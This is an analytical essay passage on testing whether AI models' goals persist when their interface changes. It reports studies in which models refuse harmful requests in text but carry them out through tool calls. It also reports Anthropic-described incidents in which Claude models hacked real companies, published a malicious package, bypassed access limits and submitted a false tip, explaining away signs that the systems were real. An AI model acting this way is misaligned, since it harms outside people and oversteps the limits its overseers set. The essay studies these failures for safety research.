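A wrong goal would make a better test, because the instruction could not explain its survival. Suppose researchers train several robot arms to touch a red block that always lies under a lamp, then separate the block from the lamp. Some arms reach for the block and others for the patch of table under the lamp. The researchers then fit each arm with a different gripper, give it time to adjust without reward, and repeat the test. If the arms that went to the lamp still go there, making whatever movements the new grippers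 require, their mistaken goal has survived the change.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A language model can respond to a harmful request with text or, if it has tools, with an action. Researchers can therefore give the same request to the same network through both interfaces.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. When they strengthened the safety instructions in the system prompt, 219 such cases remained. Enforcing rules while the agents ran reduced information leaks from all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden tool calls.

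*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use on 2,304 prompts from different domains and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its safety with tools. In the most extreme case, a model given tools went ahead with 66% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat.

The study also examined activity inside five of the models. In four of them, the internal signal behind refusals in chat was weaker when the model was selecting an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. This suggests that part of what makes a model refuse in chat does not operate fully when it uses tools. But in four of the five models, restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls. In most of those cases, the model stopped making the unsafe call without making a safe one instead.

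Strengthening the signal mostly made the models refuse, as one would expect of a safeguard that training had attached to chat. If the signal represented a concern about harm, strengthening it might instead have made them look for a harmless way to do the job. Similarly, Hahm and colleagues found that making Llama begin with "I can't" stopped it from doing harmful tasks but also many harmless ones. However, the signal accounts for only some of the unsafe calls, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

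Neither study shows that tools gave a model a new goal, since the network was the same throughout. A model that avoids harm in conversation but causes it through tools pursues neither consistently, so "avoiding harm" overstates what it had learned. A safeguard that works in only one format explains this behaviour as well as two goals selected by the format of the request would, and it also explains how a single response can contain both a refusal and the forbidden action.

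An experimenter could make a similar comparison with image input, for example between a typed request and a photograph of the same request on paper. A model that complies only with the photograph might have misread it, so the experimenter would first have to check that the model can transcribe the words. Including photographs of harmless requests would also help show whether the model treats all photographed text differently.

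### When the simulation was connected to the internet

Several Claude models have acted through an interface that differed from the one their instructions described. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four such cases. They arose in security exercises, built by an outside company, in which a model had to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products.

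Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

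When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents, in July, it considered them closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had decided it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now judges that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a task. It found no sign that any model had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

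We cannot tell from the incidents alone what effect the live connection had. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that they were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". They involved different models and targets, and Anthropic found them by searching its records for problems. The wider of its two searches covered about 481 million transcripts.

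If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, the interface had not changed from its point of view, and it was pursuing the same goal as it would have in a sealed exercise, only with different consequences. Anthropic tested this explanation by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly labelled them that way in its written reasoning only about 1% of the time. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the run it mostly explained it away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

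Anthropic also restarted the run from intermediate points after editing what the model had just observed. Unlike the incidents, these replays are controlled comparisons, because the network and the earlier history are the same in each condition. In replays from shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, signs of a real system raised the share in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When the output explicitly stated that the connection led to the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

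A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. These results fit an agent that aims to complete its exercise whether or not the network is real, and that holds back mainly when it has recently been given an explicit instruction to do so. They do not suggest that the live connection gave it a new aim. However, another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' responses in the longer replays, and the tested model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing what it had already started.

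Another case shows that this behaviour does not require hidden internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Because the tests differed in other ways, we cannot use this rate to judge whether believing it is in a simulation makes a model more reckless.

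Training seems to make a large difference even when the interface stays the same. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

The September assessment considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including US government sites. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and got around limits on data access and on its own web tool. Anthropic judged these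 actions much less severe than the earlier incidents and said they had minimal impact on the world.

*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, covers four unintended behaviors that Anthropic disclosed from evaluations of its Claude models. The cases described in detail came from tasks such as web searches and filling in forms. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that when a model could not finish its task as given, it worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic also thinks that clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of them. One would expect this kind of persistence if an agent's goal of finishing the task carries over to a new setting more reliably than the limits on how it may do so.

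One case can be explained with even less reference to goals. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On an offline copy of the page, the same keystrokes would have reached nobody. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents such harm during testing but does not change the models' tendency to submit the form.

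### What swaps and inspection could establish

A single interface swap is rarely enough to show that a pattern of behaviour reflects a goal. For the models that refuse in chat but act through tools, two additional tests would separate three explanations:

| Explanation | Asked whether the tool call would do harm | Given a second, harmless tool that also completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids harm but does not notice it in tool calls | Answers no | Chooses without regard to harm |
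| The model avoids harm, but completing the task matters more to it | Answers yes | Chooses the harmless tool |
| The model learned only to write refusals | Answers yes | Chooses without regard to harm |

Asking the model about harm may draw its attention to something it would otherwise have missed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers depended on how the questions were phrased. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, and in 13% otherwise.

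Instead of asking the model, researchers can look inside the network to check whether information about harm is present while the model is choosing a tool. If it is absent, the model has probably not noticed the harm. If it is present, they can change it and see whether the choice changes too, as was done with the refusal signal. This is difficult with current methods. Anthropic used two tools. One describes a model's internal activity in paragraphs of text, which can include invented details, and the other only scores how closely the activity matches single words. Anthropic considers both harder to interpret than the model's written reasoning, and describes what they revealed about Mythos 5 as weak evidence.

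Inspecting a network's internals could also provide evidence about its goals that observing its behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what can be inferred from a policy alone, and two networks can produce the same policy in different ways. One might look up a fixed response to each image, while another predicts the results of several actions and compares them. Finding the second mechanism would be evidence against the description in which the robot has no goals.

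Some of the ambiguity would remain, however. Suppose researchers find a number inside the dishwashing robot that rises as the dishes get cleaner, and the robot chooses whichever action makes it highest. They could equally flip the number's sign and say that the robot chooses whichever action makes it lowest. Both descriptions fit the same mechanism, so concluding that the robot wants clean dishes still requires assuming that it is not trying to fail.

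Given that assumption, the two methods work better together. Suppose researchers find activity in the dishwashing robot's network that tracks how full the cupboard is, and show that artificially raising this activity makes the robot stop stacking early. They then fit a new arm and camera, let the robot adapt, and repeat the intervention. If the robot again stops early, the same internal state controls its behaviour in both bodies, which would be good evidence that its goal has survived. If it carries on stacking, they cannot conclude that the goal has changed, because the network may now track the cupboard in some other way.
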